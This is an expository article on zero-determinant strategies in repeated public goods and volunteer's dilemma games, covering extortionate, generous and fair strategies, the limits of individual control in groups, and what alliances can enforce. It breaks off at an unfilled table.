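# Extortion and alliances in repeated multiplayer games: zero-determinant strategies and public-goods cooperation

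## Public goods games and the discovery of payoff-controlling strategies, up to 2012

A zero-determinant (ZD) strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that fixes a linear relation between a player's own long-run payoff and the average payoff of the other players, whatever the others do. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) described these strategies for two-player games. Other theorists soon extended the idea to larger groups, where it bears on the older problem of how people who share the benefits of a common project can keep one another contributing to it.

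### The public goods game

The usual model of that problem is the public goods game. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put an amount c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and all n players then share it equally, including those who put nothing in. Contributing counts as cooperation and withholding as defection. A player with j contributing co-players receives

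- rc(j+1)/n − c for contributing
- rcj/n for withholding

Withholding therefore raises a player's payoff by c(1 − r/n). This gain is positive because r is smaller than n, and it does not depend on j, so a player who cares only about their own payoff need not guess what the others will do.

With seven players, r = 3 and c = 1, each unit contributed is tripled, but only 3/7 of a unit, about 0.43, returns to the contributor. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.57, whatever the others do. If all seven contribute, each earns 2. If one stops, that player earns 2.57 and the other six earn 1.57 each. A lone contributor loses 0.57 and gives each of the others 0.43. But if all seven withhold their contributions for this reason, each earns 0 instead of 2.

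Every player contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the game is played only once, this is the only equilibrium. With two players and r between 1 and 2, the public goods game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

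### Reciprocity and the size of the group

Repetition changes the players' incentives because they can respond to each other's past choices. Theorists usually assume infinitely many rounds and score each player by the average payoff per round, which makes any one-off gain negligible. Suppose all seven players contribute until somebody withholds, and never contribute again after that. A player who deviates gets 2.57 once and then at most 0 per round, so their long-run average falls from 2 to at most 0. Universal contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is universal withholding, since nobody gains by contributing alone to a group that never responds. Many other equilibria exist. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) recalls that the so-called folk theorem establishes many for games like the prisoner's dilemma, and that in most of them one player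 earns more than the other.

A strategy for a repeated game can depend on the entire history of play, but much of the theory uses memory-one strategies, which set the probability of cooperating based only on the previous round's outcome. In a two-player game, such a strategy consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. In a larger group, it consists of one probability for each combination of the player's own last move and the number of co-players who cooperated, which makes fourteen for a group of seven.

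The best-known memory-one strategy is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) revisit this history in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*. Tit-for-Tat's success made reciprocity look like a good answer to the temptation to defect in two-player games.

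The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argued in 1988 that repeated interaction does not allow reciprocity to evolve in large groups of self-interested players. They considered the group version of Tit-for-Tat that seemed natural at the time, a threshold rule under which a player contributes if at least m co-players contributed in the last round.

The threshold m is hard to choose. In the group of seven, suppose six players use m = 5 and the seventh never contributes. Each of the six still sees five contributing co-players and keeps contributing, so the free rider gets 2.57 per round indefinitely. Raising the threshold to m = 6 prevents this, because one player's refusal to contribute now makes all the others stop. But a rule this strict benefits its users only if all seven players follow it. If one in ten players in a population follows it and groups form at random,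 the chance that a follower's six co-players are all followers is one in a million, compared with one in ten for the single co-player in a pair.

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, give two further reasons for the pessimism: reputations are harder to track in a large group, and each individual has less influence on the rest. A player who withholds a contribution lowers each co-player's payoff by rc/n, which is 0.43 in a group of seven but only 0.03 in a group of a hundred if r stays at 3. A contributor also cannot withhold from a free rider alone, so retaliation hurts the other contributors just as much.

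The argument about thresholds is convincing for threshold rules, but these are only a small part of the memory-one strategies, and they respond in an all-or-nothing way to the level of cooperation in the group. Hilbe and colleagues point out that researchers had concentrated on threshold rules and paid little attention to rules that respond proportionately. Researchers had little reason to expect that a single player could do better with proportional rules until the unexpected discovery of payoff-controlling strategies in the two-player game.

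### What Press and Dyson found

The discovery began with a computer program that kept crashing, as Press recounted in *On “Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent”* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He was searching for pairs of memory-one strategies that neither player could defect from without being hurt. The search failed at a different point each time, and all the points lay exactly on a plane. His code assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which was not true at those points. Press showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

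Those equations concern two players, X and Y, in a prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 0. For each outcome of the last round, take the probability that X cooperates next, and subtract 1 if X has just cooperated. The result measures how far X's behaviour shifts. Now suppose X chooses the four probabilities so that this shift always equals αx + βy + γ, where x and y are the two players' payoffs in the last round and α, β and γ are constants of X's choosing. Then the long-run average payoffs s(X) and s(Y) obey

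α·s(X) + β·s(Y) + γ = 0

whatever Y does. Press and Dyson proved this by writing the averages in terms of determinants, one of which vanishes when X plays in this way; hence the name of the strategies. The constants are not entirely free, since the four probabilities must all lie between 0 and 1.

Extortion is one use of the recipe. If X wants a surplus over the mutual-defection payoff three times as large as Y's, the shift has to be proportional to (x − 1) − 3(y − 1), where 3 is the extortion factor. A scaling constant, here 1/26, keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

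| Last round | Payoffs to X and Y | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Y cooperates in every round. X then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven on average and defects in the other four. Y gets 3 when X cooperates and 0 when X defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are therefore 0.91 for Y and 2.73 for X, the one-to-three ratio that X set out to enforce.

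Y scores highest by always cooperating, which is also the best outcome for X. If Y defects in every round, X soon stops cooperating too, and both average 1. If Y chooses by a fair coin toss each round, Y averages 1.52 and X 2.56, again with surpluses in the ratio of one to three. A longer memory doesn't help Y, because Press and Dyson show that against a memory-one player, any longer-memory strategy has a memory-one equivalent that yields the same scores.

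In *Extortion*, Milinski (2021) writes that an extortioner usually answers cooperation with cooperation but sometimes defects, and answers defection with defection. The strategy in the table differs slightly because it forgives half of the defections made when X cooperated. A larger scaling constant, 1/13, would remove this forgiveness without changing the ratio of surpluses.

X's gains from extortion are limited because X has to leave Y some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, X's best possible score approaches 13/3, about 4.33, while Y's falls towards 1, which Y can get by always defecting. To test whether a learning opponent would come to comply, Press and Dyson simulated a Y who makes small adjustments that raise Y's own score, against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, and in many more they tried, Y ended up cooperating fully, with scores of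 1.59 for Y and 3.94 for X. They had no general proof that this must happen.

If Y sees that X could be brought to change strategy, Y may instead refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss in the hope of better terms. The repeated prisoner's dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes an unequal split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with little. As Press and Dyson point out, refusal is pointless if X has fixed a strategy and will not reconsider it.

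The folk theorem had long allowed for unequal outcomes, but as equilibria, which depend on both players' strategies. A zero-determinant strategy lets one player enforce the payoff relation alone. Part of this finding had a precedent. In the discussion on Edge, the evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak noted that in 1997 they and a colleague had published strategies for fixing an opponent's payoff, though they had not found the wider class.

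### Four families of strategies

A ZD strategy enforces a line described by two numbers, which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) calls the baseline payoff and the slope. The baseline payoff is what each player earns when everyone uses the same strategy. The slope is how much the co-player's payoff rises when the strategist's payoff rises by one unit. For an extortioner, the slope equals one divided by the extortion factor.

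An extortionate strategy has the mutual-defection payoff as its baseline and a slope between 0 and 1, so its user takes the larger share of any surplus. A generous strategy has a slope in the same range but uses the mutual-cooperation payoff as its baseline, so its user bears the larger share of any loss when play falls short of full cooperation. A fair strategy, such as Tit-for-Tat, has a slope of 1, and its user always earns the same as the co-player. An equalizer has a slope of 0 and fixes the co-player's payoff at a chosen value, which in the prisoner's dilemma can be anything from the mutual-defection payoff to the mutual-cooperation payoff. No player can fix their own payoff in this way.

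The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example from each family for the conventional payoffs. The probabilities below are in the same order as the outcomes in the table above, and each pair of payoffs lists the strategy user's payoff before the opponent's.

| Family | Probabilities of cooperating | Baseline | Slope | Payoffs if the opponent always cooperates | Payoffs if the opponent always defects |
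|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 1 and 1 |
| Generous | 1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 3 and 3 | 0.78 and 1.89 |
| Fair (Tit-for-Tat) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | any | 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Equalizer | 3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 3.67 and 2 | 0.75 and 2 |

Always cooperating is also the opponent's best response to the generous strategy, because anything less than full cooperation lowers the opponent's payoff and lowers the generous player's payoff by twice as much.

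### The reply, and the problem of groups

In the same discussion on Edge, Sigmund and Nowak pointed out that extortioners do badly against each other. If each player's surplus must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. Neither extortioner ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so once both defect, they defect in every later round. An extortioner comes out far ahead against a naive learner, but successful strategies tend to spread, and extortioners then increasingly meet one another. Two generous players, by contrast, earn the full 3 each.

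In *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commentary published with the original paper, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) ran an Axelrod-style tournament of nineteen strategies, including the new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a generous ZD strategy had the highest total score but won the fourth-fewest individual matches. An extortionate one had the second-lowest score but the second-most wins, a reversal that Dyson found dramatic.

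The tournament is weaker evidence than the algebra. Its details are unclear in the published text, according to *Overview of strategies*, in the documentation of the Axelrod library, a software package that reproduces such contests. Rankings also depend on which strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the full range. But two extortioners bring each other down to the mutual-defection payoff whatever other strategies enter, which is evidence against extortion as a general way to succeed.

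All of this work concerned two-player games, and *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015) notes that reciprocity in larger groups had received considerably less study. In a two-player game, X's control over Y depends on responses that affect only Y. In a group of seven, each response affects all six other players, some of whom may have contributed all along, and each of the six can make up for or undo what another does. The two-player result left open whether one player could still tie the others' average payoff to that player's own, how unequal a relation one player could impose as the group grew, and whether several players acting together could impose a more unequal one.

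## What a single player can enforce in a group, 2014

In a group of any size, a single player can tie the average payoff of the others to the player's own. Two teams proved this independently in 2014. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) extended Press and Dyson's determinants from two players to many. Hilbe and colleagues gave a shorter proof that also covers other social dilemmas. Both teams found that the range of payoff relations a single player can enforce is narrower in larger groups, and that some relations become impossible to enforce.

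### Akin's lemma

The shorter proof starts from a fact about behaviour that does not depend on payoffs. The mathematician Ethan Akin had used this fact for the two-player game.

In a group of any size, a player with a memory-one strategy contributes in the next round with a probability p that depends only on the last round. Let a be 1 if the player contributed in the last round and 0 if not. The difference p − a is the same shift in behaviour used in the two-player recipe. Let q(m) be the probability, calculated before the game begins, that the player contributes in round m.

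1. The expected value of a in round m is q(m).
2. The expected value of p after round m is the probability of contributing in the next round, q(m+1).
3. The expected shift after round m is therefore q(m+1) − q(m).
4. Now add up the expected shifts for rounds 1 to M. Every term from q(2) to q(M) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only q(M+1) − q(1) remains.
5. Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The average shift per round therefore lies between −1/M and 1/M.

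As the number of rounds grows, the average shift per round in a player's probability of contributing tends to zero, a result known as Akin's lemma. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over a thousand rounds, for example, the average shift is 0.0007.

The co-players influence every q(m) by influencing which outcomes occur, but q(m) is a probability, so they cannot make it rise or fall without limit. The lemma therefore holds even if they remember the whole game, use different strategies from one another, or plan their moves together.

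### From behaviour to payoffs

Let x be the player's payoff in the last round and y the average payoff of the co-players in that round. A ZD player chooses three numbers, s, l and φ (the Greek letter phi, here always positive), and sets

probability of contributing next = a + φ[s·x + (1 − s)·l − y]

The shift now equals φ times the bracket. By Akin's lemma, the average shift tends to zero, and since φ is a fixed positive number, the average of the bracket must also tend to zero. The averages of x and y are the long-run payoffs, so

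co-players' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

This is the relation that the player set out to enforce, and the proof assumes nothing about the co-players' strategies.

The slope s and the baseline payoff l mean the same as in the two-player game. When s = 1, l drops out of the equation.

The final payoff relation does not contain φ, but φ affects how closely the relation holds in games of limited length. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor, and it corresponds to the scaling constant in Press and Dyson's recipe. Since the average shift over M rounds is at most 1/M in size, the two sides of the relation can differ by at most 1/(φM). With φ = 1 and payoffs in units of one contribution, the relation is guaranteed to hold to within 0.01 after 100 rounds. With φ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 1,000 rounds, because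 a player with a small φ mostly repeats their own last move and corrects the payoffs slowly.

Hilbe and colleagues also checked the result numerically. In one example, a player in a four-person public goods game used a generous strategy with a slope of 2/3 against 10,000 randomly drawn sets of co-players' strategies. The payoffs fell along the predicted line.

### Strategies for the public goods game

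Since everyone gets the same share of the pot, payoffs within a round differ only by what each player paid in. If j of the n − 1 co-players contributed, the player's payoff minus the co-players' average is

x − y = c[j/(n−1) − a]

With s = 1 and φ = 1/c, the formula for the next move becomes a + j/(n−1) − a, or j/(n−1). The player contributes with a probability equal to the share of co-players who contributed in the last round, a strategy called proportional Tit-for-Tat. In the long run, the player contributes exactly as often as the average co-player and therefore earns the same payoff.

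With two players, the rule reduces to ordinary Tit-for-Tat. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that it extends Tit-for-Tat to groups more naturally than the threshold rules from earlier work, which guarantee neither a linear payoff relation nor a fair one.

Other slopes add a correction to proportional Tit-for-Tat. If φ stays at 1/c, the probability of contributing is

j/(n−1) + (1 − s)(l − x)/c

An extortioner has l = 0, so they contribute less than proportional Tit-for-Tat prescribes after any round in which they made a profit. A generous player has l = rc − c, the payoff from full cooperation, and contributes more than proportional Tit-for-Tat prescribes after any round that paid them less than that. Written out, the probabilities are:

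| Strategy | After contributing | After withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional Tit-for-Tat | j/(n−1) | j/(n−1) |
| Extortionate | j/(n−1) − (1−s)[r(j+1)/n − 1] | j/(n−1) − (1−s)rj/n |
| Generous | j/(n−1) + (1−s)r(n−j−1)/n | j/(n−1) + (1−s)[r(n−j)/n − 1] |

In the same group of seven, with r = 3 and c = 1, a slope of 2/3 gives an extortioner an extortion factor of 1.5. If j co-players contributed in the previous round, the extortioner contributes with probability (j+8)/42 after contributing and j/42 after withholding. Even when all six co-players contributed, these probabilities are only 1/3 and 1/7. For a generous player with the same slope, they are (j+36)/42 and (j+28)/42, so a generous player who was the only contributor contributes again with probability 6/7.

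The next table gives long-run payoffs against three kinds of company, with the strategy user's payoff before the co-players' average.

| Strategy | All six always contribute | Three always contribute, three never do | None ever contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Tit-for-Tat | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Extortionate, slope 2/3 | 2.47 and 1.65 | 1.24 and 0.82 | 0 and 0 |
| Generous, slope 2/3 | 2 and 2 | 0.76 and 1.18 | −0.47 and 0.35 |

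In each match with a surplus, the extortioner gets one and a half times its co-players' average payoff. The generous player's payoff falls short of 2 by one and a half times as much as its co-players' average does.

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* derives a quick way to recognise a ZD strategy in this game. The probability of contributing must change in equal steps as more co-players contribute. The gap between the probability after contributing and the probability after withholding must also be the same however many co-players contributed. In a group of seven, three numbers therefore determine all fourteen probabilities. A threshold rule fails this test in any group of three or more, because the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at one point and stays flat elsewhere.

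### Which relations are possible

A player cannot enforce every combination of slope and baseline, because the formula must give probabilities between 0 and 1. After the player contributes, a is 1, so the bracket must not be positive. After the player withholds, a is 0, so the bracket must not be negative. If both conditions hold in every possible round, a small enough φ keeps all the probabilities within range.

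These conditions can be shown on a graph with the player's own payoff on the horizontal axis, the co-players' average payoff on the vertical axis, and the line that the player wants to enforce. Every round in which the player contributes must give a point on or above the line, and every round in which the player withholds must give a point on or below it. In effect, the player contributes when that helps raise the co-players' average towards the line and withholds when that helps lower it towards the line.

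In the public goods game, payoffs change in equal steps with the number of contributors, so the extreme rounds decide the matter. For seven players with r = 3, these are:

| The player | The six co-players | Own payoff | Co-players' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | All contribute | 2 | 2 |
| Contributes | All withhold | −0.57 | 0.43 |
| Withholds | All contribute | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| Withholds | All withhold | 0 | 0 |

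A fair line always passes the test, because a player who contributes never earns more than the co-players' average in that round, and a player who withholds never earns less. Fair strategies therefore exist for every group size and every value of r. A slope above 1 always fails, because full cooperation would require a baseline of at least 2 and mutual defection would require a baseline of at most 0.

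An extortioner's line starts at the origin, and its slope is limited by the round in which the extortioner withholds and all six others contribute. The line must reach at least 1.57 where the extortioner's payoff is 2.57, so the slope must be at least 11/18 and the extortion factor at most 18/11, or about 1.64. The six co-players can guarantee themselves at least 11/18 of the extortioner's payoff by all contributing, because each then earns at least 1.57 and the extortioner at most 2.57, whatever the extortioner does.

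The general formula for the maximum extortion factor is

(n−1)r / ((n−1)r − n)

whenever the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, which means that r is at most n/(n−1), there is no maximum. In that case n − 1 contributors cannot make a profit while the remaining player free rides, so they have no guaranteed surplus to protect them. With two players, n/(n−1) is 2 and r is always smaller, which is why a two-player extortioner can choose any factor.

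Always withholding is a ZD strategy in the public goods game. The parameters in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* give it a baseline of zero and the smallest slope an extortioner can have, so in the group of seven no extortioner can enforce a more unequal ratio than an ordinary free rider gets. Any other extortionate strategy with this slope also ends in permanent withholding, because the formula gives its user no chance of contributing again after the first refusal. Milder extortioners respond to their co-players but get a smaller share of the surplus.

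Generosity has the same limit. Always contributing is a ZD strategy with the full-cooperation payoff as its baseline and a slope of 11/18. No generous player in the group of seven can bear a larger share of the losses than an unconditional contributor.

### How control shrinks as the group grows

The formula gives the following maximum extortion factors for two multiplication factors.

| Group size | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
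|---|---|---|
| 4 | No limit | 1.80 |
| 7 | 36 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 8.14 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.32 | 1.51 |
| Very large | 6 | 1.50 |

The maximum extortion factor falls towards r/(r−1) as the group grows, so in very large groups an extortioner's slope must be at least (r−1)/r. With r = 3, a single player can always take up to one and a half times the others' average, however large the group, provided that the others contribute.

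At r = 1.2 and a factor of 36, the extortioner in a group of seven earns 1.03 if all six others contribute, and each of them earns 0.03. Pan and colleagues expect little cooperation under such terms and hence little profit for the extortioner. They also recommend raising r to limit the harm a selfish player can do. A higher r does make the contributors better off and lowers the maximum factor. But at that maximum, with all the others contributing, the extortioner still earns exactly one contribution more than each of them, whether r is 1.2 or 3.

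Equalizers fare worse, because in some groups none exist. An equalizer's line is horizontal at the chosen value l. In the group of seven with r = 3, the co-players average only 0.43 when the player contributes and they all withhold, so l can be at most 0.43. They average 1.57 when the player withholds and they all contribute, so l must be at least 1.57. No value satisfies both conditions. The co-players can change their average by 1.57 through their own choices, and the player, whose contribution changes it by only 0.43, cannot cancel that out.

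A single player can be an equalizer only if n is at most 2r/(r−1), or equivalently if r is at most n/(n−2). At r = 3 this allows no more than three players, but a public goods game with r = 3 needs at least four, so no equalizer exists at that multiplication factor. Hilbe and colleagues distinguish three ranges of r, which for a group of seven work out as follows:

- Up to about 1.17, the player can fix the co-players' average at any value from mutual defection to full cooperation.
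- From there up to 1.4, only some of these values are possible. At r = 1.2, for instance, the player can choose a value between about 0.03 and 0.17, although full cooperation would pay 0.20.
- Above 1.4, there are no equalizers.

### The derivation with determinants

Pan and colleagues reached the same limits for the public goods game by a longer calculation. They listed all 2ⁿ outcomes of a round, 128 for seven players, and put the probabilities of moving between them in a matrix. Subtracting 1 from every diagonal entry and adding certain columns together produces a column that depends only on one player's strategy. Replacing the last column with any combination of the players' payoffs gives a determinant proportional to that combination's long-run average. If the player chooses a strategy that makes their own column equal to the last one, the determinant is zero, and so is the average.

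This argument needs the sequence of outcomes to settle into the same long-run pattern however the game began. That condition can fail in simple cases, such as a group where everyone uses proportional Tit-for-Tat, because full cooperation and full defection each last forever once they occur. Akin's lemma covers such a group and also gives the error bound for finite games. Pan and colleagues also have to extend Press and Dyson's theorem about longer memories to groups before they can consider only memory-one opponents. In the published version, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) acknowledge the alternative proof and describe it as the more intuitive way to see why the strategies work in groups.

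Their numbers look different because of two conventions. First, their players keep any endowment they do not contribute, so mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Second, their extortion ratio compares the player's surplus with the sum of the co-players' surpluses, not with the average. For seven players and r = 3, their maximum ratio is 3/11, and multiplying it by the six co-players gives the same 18/11.

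Pan and colleagues simulated a three-player game with r = 1.6, where the maximum extortion factor is 16 on the scale of averages. One of their strategies has a factor of 15.8. A player using it contributes with a probability of about 0.87 after contributing and almost never after withholding, so the strategy is already close to permanent free riding. Over 50,000 games against randomly chosen strategies, the payoffs lay on a straight line, as they also did when the player used an equalizer. The payoffs spread over a two-dimensional area when the player used a memory-one strategy without the ZD property.

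Unlike a reciprocator, the equalizer in this test is more likely to contribute after a round in which nobody contributed (probability 0.31) than after one in which everybody did (0.08). Its user raises the co-players' average payoff when they do little for one another and rarely helps when they do well on their own. Pan and colleagues also prove that, as in the two-player game, a player in a group cannot fix their own payoff.

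### Averages and individuals

The payoff relation constrains only the average of the co-players' payoffs. In the earlier example of a group with three permanent contributors and three permanent free riders, the extortioner earns 1.24 and the others average 0.82, as intended. But the contributors earn only 0.32 each, while the free riders earn 1.32 each, more than the extortioner. A fair player in the same group earns the co-players' average of 1 but does not reduce the inequality among them, since the contributors still earn 0.5 each and the free riders 1.5 each.

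A player might try to solve this by singling out one co-player and responding to who contributed as well as to how many did. The geometric test still applies, with the target's payoff in place of the average, and two rounds in the group of seven show how little it permits:

- If the player and the target both withhold while the other five contribute, both of them earn 2.14. The player withheld, so the line must pass through or above this point.
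- If only the player and the target contribute, both of them lose 0.14. The player contributed, so the line must pass through or below this point.

A line with a slope below 1 crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs at its baseline, and lies above the diagonal to the left of the crossing and below it to the right. The baseline would therefore have to be both at least 2.14 and at most −0.14, which is impossible. A line with a slope of 1 is the diagonal itself, and both points lie on it. The player can therefore be fair to the target by copying the target's last move, but cannot extort from the target, be generous to the target in the ZD sense or fix the target's payoff.

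This is because the other five players affect the target's payoff as much as the player does. The same two rounds rule out everything except fairness in any social dilemma with more than three players, and also in the public goods game with three players.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The proof from Akin's lemma doesn't use the public goods payoffs, so it applies to other games too. Hilbe and colleagues consider every social dilemma in which all players face the same payoffs and three conditions hold: players always prefer their co-players to cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators in the same round, and full cooperation is better than full defection. They prove that fair, extortionate and generous strategies exist in all of these games, and that the range of relations a single player can enforce shrinks as the group grows, at a rate that depends on the game.

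Their contrasting example is the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, which extra volunteers don't increase. Each volunteer pays a cost c that is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

Proportional Tit-for-Tat is fair in this game as well, because payoffs within a round again differ only by who paid the cost. For an extortioner, the limiting round is now the one in which the extortioner holds back and exactly one other player volunteers. The extortioner gets b, while the co-players average b − c/(n−1), which is almost as much in a large group. The maximum extortion factor is therefore

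(n−1)b / ((n−1)b − c)

In a volunteer's dilemma with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the largest extortion factor a single player can enforce is 3 with two players but only 1.125 with seven, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. In a large group, the player can enforce almost nothing beyond equal payoffs, because the co-players need only one volunteer among them to get the full benefit and can spread the cost of volunteering over the whole group. In a large public goods game with r = 3, by contrast, a single player can still enforce a factor of up to 1.5.

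The term "generous" also loses part of its meaning. Generous strategies take as their baseline the payoff when everyone volunteers, which is 0.5 in this example. That outcome is wasteful, because a single volunteer in a group of seven would give an average of about 1.36. When the group does better than 0.5, a slope below 1 gives the supposedly generous player more than the co-players' average. With more than two players, no single player can be an equalizer. To fix the co-players' average at some value, the player would need them to average at least that value whenever the player volunteers and at most that value whenever the player holds back. But the co-players average b − c when everyone volunteers, and more than that when the player holds back and only one of them volunteers.

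## What an alliance can enforce on outsiders, 2014

Players who act together can impose payoff relations that none of them could impose alone. *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2014) extends the theory of ZD strategies to alliances, which are groups of players, called allies, who agree on a joint strategy. Everyone else in the game is an outsider. Outsiders may play any way they like and may even form their own alliance. The theory assumes that the allies keep to their agreement.

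### Two kinds of alliance

The paper has two models of an alliance, which differ in how closely the allies coordinate. In a strategy alliance, the allies agree on one ZD strategy before the game starts and then each apply it independently, so some may contribute in a round while others withhold. In a synchronized alliance, all the allies take the same action in every round. Because most ZD strategies prescribe probabilities, these allies need a way to settle each move together, such as a shared coin toss.

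A synchronized alliance acts like one large player. Akin's lemma applies to its joint move as it does to a single player's, so the alliance can use the single-player formula to enforce a linear relation between the allies' payoff and the outsiders' average payoff.

The alliance has more influence than a single player because its members contribute together. In the group of seven with r = 3 and c = 1, each outsider gets 0.43 from one contribution and 1.71 from four.

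### Adding up the allies' relations

The payoff relation that a strategy alliance enforces follows from the relations its members enforce individually. Suppose k of the n players are allies who use the same ZD strategy with slope s and baseline l. Each ally makes the average payoff of the other n − 1 players, k − 1 of whom are also allies, equal to s times the ally's own payoff plus (1 − s)l. Let A be the allies' average payoff and B the outsiders' average payoff.

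1. Add up the k relations. The right-hand sides come to k[sA + (1 − s)l].
2. On the left, each ally's payoff appears k − 1 times, once for each fellow ally, and each outsider's payoff appears k times. The total is k[(k−1)A + (n−k)B]/(n−1).
3. Set the two sides equal, divide by k and solve for B.

The result is

B = e·A + (1 − e)·l, where e = [s(n−1) − (k−1)]/(n−k)

The number e is the alliance's effective slope. It equals s for a single player and is smaller than s for a larger alliance when s is below 1. The baseline stays the same.

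If four allies in the group of seven each use an extortionate strategy with a slope of 5/8, they individually have an extortion factor of only 1.6. Together they have a factor of 4, because their effective slope is (6 × 5/8 − 3)/3, or 1/4. When each ally earns 1, the other six players must average 5/8, or 3.75 in total. The three other allies earn 3 of that, which leaves 0.75 for the three outsiders, or 0.25 each.

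The calculation relies on the allies earning the same payoff in the long run, which they do even though they act independently. Each ally's relation ties that ally's payoff to the group's total payoff. This total is the same for everyone, so allies with the same strategy must earn the same payoff.

Allies rarely contribute under this strategy. If j of the other six players contributed in the last round, an ally contributes next with probability (j+36)/168 if it contributed in that round and j/168 if it did not. Even if all six contributed, these probabilities are only 1/4 and 1/28.

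Fair players gain no extra control by forming an alliance. When each ally's slope is 1, the alliance's effective slope is also 1, whatever its size, so fair allies together enforce the same equality that each enforces alone.

In games of limited length, an alliance enforces its relation less exactly than a single player does. After M rounds, the possible error is 1/(φM) for a single player and (n−1)/(n−k) times that for an alliance. For the four allies in the example, who have φ = 1, the possible error after 100 rounds is 0.02, twice that of a single player.

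### Weighting allies and outsiders differently

Allies do not have to count every other player equally. An ally can tie their own payoff to a weighted average of the others' payoffs, with weight w on each fellow ally and weight v on each outsider, where all the weights add up to 1. Adding up the relations as before gives

e = [s − (k−1)w] / [1 − (k−1)w]

To apply such a strategy, an ally has to know who contributed as well as how many did.

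The weights matter because independent allies sometimes act differently from one another. Suppose extortionate allies gave each other no weight and looked only at the outsiders. In a round where one ally contributes and everyone else withholds, every player who withheld earns 0.43. An extortioner who has just withheld needs the others' average to be on or below the extortionate line, which is below 0.43 when the extortioner earns 0.43. The outsiders' average is 0.43, so it is above the line. No probability of contributing can correct for that, so these allies cannot extort at all. If they give enough weight to the ally who contributed and lost 0.57, the weighted average falls to the line.

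Equal weights are enough for extortion and generosity in the public goods game, but equalizers and some other relations require more weight on fellow allies. Heavy weights make the allies imitate each other. An ally who contributed while the others withheld earned less than they did, so it becomes less likely to contribute again, and an ally who withheld while the others contributed becomes more likely to contribute. Rounds in which the allies act differently then no longer restrict what they can enforce. The remaining restrictions come from rounds in which they all act alike, which are the only rounds a synchronized alliance faces.

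This is why a strategy alliance of up to half the group can enforce the same payoff relations as a synchronized alliance of the same size. In the public goods game, it is enough for each ally to give every fellow ally r times as much weight as every outsider. When the allies outnumber the outsiders, a synchronized alliance can also enforce some steeply negative slopes, which make the outsiders' payoff fall quickly as the allies' payoff rises. A strategy alliance may need still heavier weights on fellow allies to match those. The less weight the outsiders get, the more rounds the alliance needs to bring their payoff close to the intended value, which is a drawback in shorter games.

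### When extortion has no upper limit

The largest extortion factor depends on the round in which all the allies withhold and all the outsiders contribute. In units of one contribution, each ally earns r(n−k)/n in that round and each outsider earns r(n−k)/n − 1. The outsiders can bring about at least this ratio by contributing in every round, so the maximum extortion factor is

(n−k)r / ((n−k)r − n)

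as long as the denominator is positive. With k = 1, this is the formula for a single player.

As for a single player, there is no maximum if the denominator is zero or negative, which happens when

k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r

An alliance with at least this share of the group can choose any extortion factor. In the group of seven with r = 3, the critical share is two thirds, so the alliance needs at least five members. The table gives the maximum factor for each alliance size and the payoffs at that factor if the outsiders always contribute. With five or six allies the factor has no maximum, so the table gives the values the payoffs approach as the factor grows.

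| Allies | Maximum extortion factor | Each ally's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
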